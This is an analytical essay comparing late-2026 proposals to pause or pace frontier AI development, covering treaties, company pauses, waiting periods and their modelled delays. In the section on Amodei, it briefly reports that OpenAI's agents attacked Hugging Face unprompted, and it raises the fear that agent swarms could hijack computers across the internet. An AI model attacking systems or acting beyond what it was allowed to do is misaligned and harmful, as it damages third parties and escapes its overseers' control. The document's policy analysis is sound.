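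Several AI companies have put conditional pauses in their safety policies, but each company judges for itself whether the conditions are met. The evaluation that scored one such promise at 25 percent in December 2025 did so partly because the promise lacked a threshold. Anthropic's recent decisions show how much discretion a company keeps even when it does hold back. In November 2026 it postponed training its next model by six weeks, until January. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models until it gets better at detecting misuse (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

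Each halt has a condition for ending, but Anthropic alone decides whether it has met that condition. No incident prompted the training delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the AI safety community was increasingly criticising Anthropic at the time of the announcement. The company's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading, so investors apparently didn't see the delay as a serious loss, though share prices move for many reasons.

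### A worldwide halt

The proposal that goes furthest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and every other country would eventually join.

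The treaty limits the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Better algorithms would make models below the limit steadily more capable, so the treaty also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect.

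An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The halt would end when people could develop superintelligence without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. According to the proposal, a smaller agreement would probably not be enough. The proposal estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

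Scher and colleagues don't use a launch model, but they explicitly judge even a 10 percent chance of extinction to be unacceptable, and their ranking depends on that judgement. They also think AI companies are not on track to solve alignment in time. In effect, they set a strict limit on risk and allow any length of delay to meet it.

Binder's rule shows what else a person has to believe to support the treaty. Someone who counts only people now alive, with a mortality rate of 2.5 percent a year, should keep waiting at a 10 percent risk only if safety work reduces the risk at a rate above 22.5 percent a year. Below that rate, deaths from other causes outweigh the gain. In a 30-year halt, just over half of the people now alive would die. But someone who wants humanity to survive, and puts the other threats to it at 0.1 percent a year, should keep waiting at a 10 percent risk even if safety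 work reduces it at a rate of only 1 percent a year. The case for a halt that lasts decades therefore depends on either concern for future generations or very productive safety research. Neither may be needed if the risk today is far above 10 percent, as the treaty's proponents probably believe.

### A slow climb under inspection

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a different agreement between the same two countries. It is a detailed scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, not a forecast. Under the deal, AI keeps improving under inspection and superintelligence arrives in 2040, rather than in 2030 as it would without the deal. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

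People would still benefit from AI during the slowdown. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the economy roughly doubles every year, and governments can extend the slowdown for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Plan A and the MIRI treaty both make safety the condition for superintelligence, so the choice between them is whether to slow development or pause it.

The AI Futures Project also has a plan for what to do until there is a deal, or if there never is one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This is an adaptive pathway with China's behaviour in negotiations as the signpost.

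Plan A specifies the option, the trigger and the exit condition, but is less clear about who the judge is. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it describes in great detail how to make the use of computing power visible to governments but contains no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap because people still have to interpret the evidence from inspections, for example to decide whether a mismatch in the chip records is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project.

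The plan also builds up "dry tinder", computing power that could rapidly speed up AI research if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that software progress pauses from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing, by about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. Gan's model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research would go about 10 times as fast after a collapse in 2033 as it would have in 2030, and about 100 times as fast after a collapse in 2040. The extra computing power could make AI safer while the deal lasts, but people would have far less time to react if the deal failed.

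How well governments run a slowdown may matter more than whether there is one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a well-executed ten-year slowdown a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future. It describes a naive slowdown as probably better than none, but sees an even larger gain in moving from a naive slowdown to a well-managed one. These are personal estimates, and the 95 percent was not calculated from a model.

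### Building the brakes first

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with 1,171 signatories in July 2026, asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By the time *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* appeared, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies.

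The signatories name no trigger, length or exit condition for a slowdown. They ask society to commit resources now so that it can slow down later if it chooses, so their case rests on option value, although they cite no model. The tools for slowing down are worth building now if people might later want them and couldn't build them fast enough then. Someone who expects governments to ignore every warning sign should put little value on these tools. The same doubt applies to radical optionality.

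The letter's signatories also write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In the two-country game, a player who thinks the danger is high will pause if it is confident enough that its rival will too. A public list of names can raise that confidence a little without obliging anyone to stop.

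### Amodei's speed limit

By September, Amodei thought the time to slow down had come, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

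He would not halt training. His plan has three steps: put outside evaluators in every frontier company, get companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The other two principles concern speed. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. According to Parekh's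 summary, they also could not cross certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an expert agency could lengthen it substantially. It is meant to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day waiting period, during which it can still use a new model for safety and security work.

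Two groups have estimated how long this would delay ASI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts the delay at about four months. Lifland's estimates are similar, which is unsurprising because both use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
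|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The delay is short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Postponing a training run causes even less delay if other research continues. Lifland's model gives a delay of only two or three days for Anthropic's six weeks, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

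A 60-day wait therefore falls well short of Amodei's extra year or two. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a wait of about 174 days would add one year, and a wait of nearly a year would add two. The required waits may be longer, because each day of waiting adds less delay in the 60-day case than in the 14-day one. Amodei's proposal lets the agency lengthen the wait, so it could reach these figures, but his initial figure doesn't match his stated aim. Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap on research computing power would gain a year.

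The rule also has to define what counts as a new model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting the waiting period when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor. Until the wait ends, staff could use that version only for safety tests, though they could continue training it. A ban on further training would tempt developers to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one named version, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

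Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the car has to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. He assumes that dangerous capabilities might be six generations of models away. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the takeoff model gives less than half of that. His criticism of the 14 days is sound if he is right about how far away dangerous capabilities are, which nobody knows.

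### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Option | Trigger | Ends when | Who judges | Belief on which it depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Pause of at least six months | None, since it was to start at once | Time runs out | Laboratories, or else governments | Six months is enough to write useful rules |
| Company pause clauses | Conditional pause | A risk the company can't mitigate | Protection catches up | The company | Companies will act against their own commercial interest |
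| MIRI treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Halt, perhaps for decades | Political will | Superintelligence can be built safely | A US–Chinese council | Alignment is far from solved, and a 10% risk is too high |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Slower development | A US–Chinese deal | Alignment is solved, around 2040 in the scenario | The two governments, by unclear procedures | The deal lasts, and better AI helps safety research |
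| *Pacing the Frontier* | Preparation for slowing | None yet | Not stated | Not stated | Someone will use the tools in time |
| Amodei's principles (Amodei) | Slower development | Each much more capable model | The wait is over and safety has kept up | An agency and licensed testers | A year or two of extra safety work is enough |

Of these proposals, Plan A has the closest connection to formal modelling, because the AI Futures Project also builds models of AI takeoff. Gould and Bostock, as outsiders, had to apply one of these models to Amodei's waiting period. A takeoff model forecasts when capabilities will arrive, but choosing the best date also requires a measure of value, which the proposers describe in words rather than equations. Readers of the 2023 letter and the July letter have to infer nearly everything.

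### How much time safety needs

Amodei and Lifland agree about embedded evaluators, mandatory tests and waiting periods, but disagree about a full pause. Amodei calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland wants one as soon as possible. Much of the disagreement comes from their different estimates of how many years of safety work people need before superintelligence.

Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he gives international coordination only a minor place in his November essay. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have a lead that long, so he concludes that it probably needs a deal with China.

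Gan's formula for safety knowledge shows roughly what each of them has to assume. The next table shows the risk that remains after a wait in which safety research continues at its usual level. It leaves out any danger during the wait. A productivity of 1 is Gan's fitted value.

| Risk without a wait | Safety productivity | Risk after 1 year | Risk after 2 years | Wait needed for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
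| 75% | 0.5 | 56% | 39% | 9.5 years |
| 75% | 1 | 39% | 16% | 4.8 years |
| 25% | 1 | 10% | 3.6% | 3.2 years |
| 25% | 2 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 1 | 3.7% | 1.3% | 2.3 years |

According to Scher and colleagues, Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. If the risk starts at 25 percent, a one-year wait at the fitted productivity of safety research lowers it to 10 percent, which few people would call very small. His position works if safety research is about twice as productive as that and the country can wait more than a year and a half. He does think the research is productive, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Lifland's position follows from a higher starting risk, lower productivity, or both.

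The disagreement is also about the size of the available lead. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. He hopes to protect that lead by restricting chip exports, blocking Chinese use of foreign data centres, and improving security for models and algorithms. These measures would help, but similar ones in Gan's two-country model gain only a few months, while Lifland wants a lead of years.

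Amodei and Lifland propose different rules for pacing for a related reason. Amodei would let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland accepts that the government should have this power, but expects disputes over its judgements because the science of assessing risk is immature. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. The choice between fixing the acceptable level of risk and fixing the dates depends on how reliable the risk assessments are.

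### How long an agreement would last

Supporters of Plan A and of the MIRI treaty both fear misaligned superintelligence and believe in verification. The AI Futures Project calls a complete international stop "Plan S" and is fairly sympathetic to it. According to Plan A (quoted in *Executive summary*), the choice between it and Plan S should depend on how stable a US–Chinese deal would be and how hard alignment and control are. A stop is better if the deal would hold and stronger AI systems would do little for safety research early on.

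Treaties don't last forever. The summary cites the START nuclear treaties, which collapsed after thirty years. If the race will resume anyway, it would be better for it to resume after years of careful progress than during a crisis.

One of Plan A's authors estimates a 35 to 40 percent risk that the deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. If that risk stays constant, the deal has a 36 to 42 percent chance of surviving intact for ten years and a 5 to 8 percent chance of surviving intact for thirty. These figures count heavily against a halt that needs decades, but Plan A itself needs a decade, and the deal would more likely than not fail before then.

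The yearly risk of collapse may not be constant. It could fall as inspectors gain experience and governments come to trust the system, or it could rise because growing computing power makes cheating more tempting, as in Gan's model of a mutual pause. People who expect the risk to fall should be more willing to support a long stop. Plan A's advantage is weakened by the fact that, after a collapse, the world would restart the race with thousands of times the computing power of 2030.

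### Disputes about speed, judges and enforcement

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the view, shared by everyone described so far, that the pace of AI capabilities is the main thing to control. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will influence the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

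If they are right, a year spent strengthening hospitals, banks and power grids may be worth more than a year's delay in training. The argument is convincing for harms that spread as people adopt AI, such as job losses. It is weaker for the danger that alarmed Amodei, because OpenAI's agents attacked other companies from inside a test, before any institution had adopted them. Resilience would still have helped, since better-defended targets are harder to hack.

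The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

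This fits the regulatory models, in which a firm wants to continue more than the public does. Amodei has since moved towards Karpf's position. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei's November essay warns against relying on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that broke ranks could endanger everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is still unconvinced by Anthropic's strategy of racing ahead to set a good example. He thinks it draws other companies into the race for superintelligence as well as into better safety practices, and that those practices are far from adequate.

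Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Chatbot subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over their leaders' public support for a slowdown, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* from September 2026. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver, while Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. A legal duty that applied to every company would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

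Strict enforcement raises fears of surveillance. Under the MIRI treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect university laboratories and small companies as well as the largest developers. Governments would look for hidden chips through intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some openings for authoritarian power, but they think the present course creates more. Amodei's waiting period would be much less intrusive because it applies only to frontier companies, but it would do nothing about a secret project.

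### What governments have done

Governments have so far done more to get information about AI than to control its pace. In September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines do not limit how fast a company may develop AI, but the auditors could later help enforce a limit.

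The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. The Reason article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* argues that it would make existing systems illegal. In November Casar described a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That would bring him closer to Amodei, who wants to use a waiting period to prevent such self-improvement.

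Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton reports that they plan to make AI a priority. One expert he quotes expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass. Another thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate after seeing the results of inaction. Parekh recalls that when Amodei first proposed pacing, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, did not, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

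States may act before Congress does, as California might with SB 27. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, but a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill would have restricted state laws more broadly. On 7 December he admitted that those limits were too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a nearly complete bill, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He promised that Anthropic would support all five of his principles in state and federal legislation.

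After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the countries should keep AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Gan's model of a mutual pause leaves out the danger of a false alarm, which an incident channel could reduce. The verified slowdown in Plan A would also need inspections and an agreed response to cheating.
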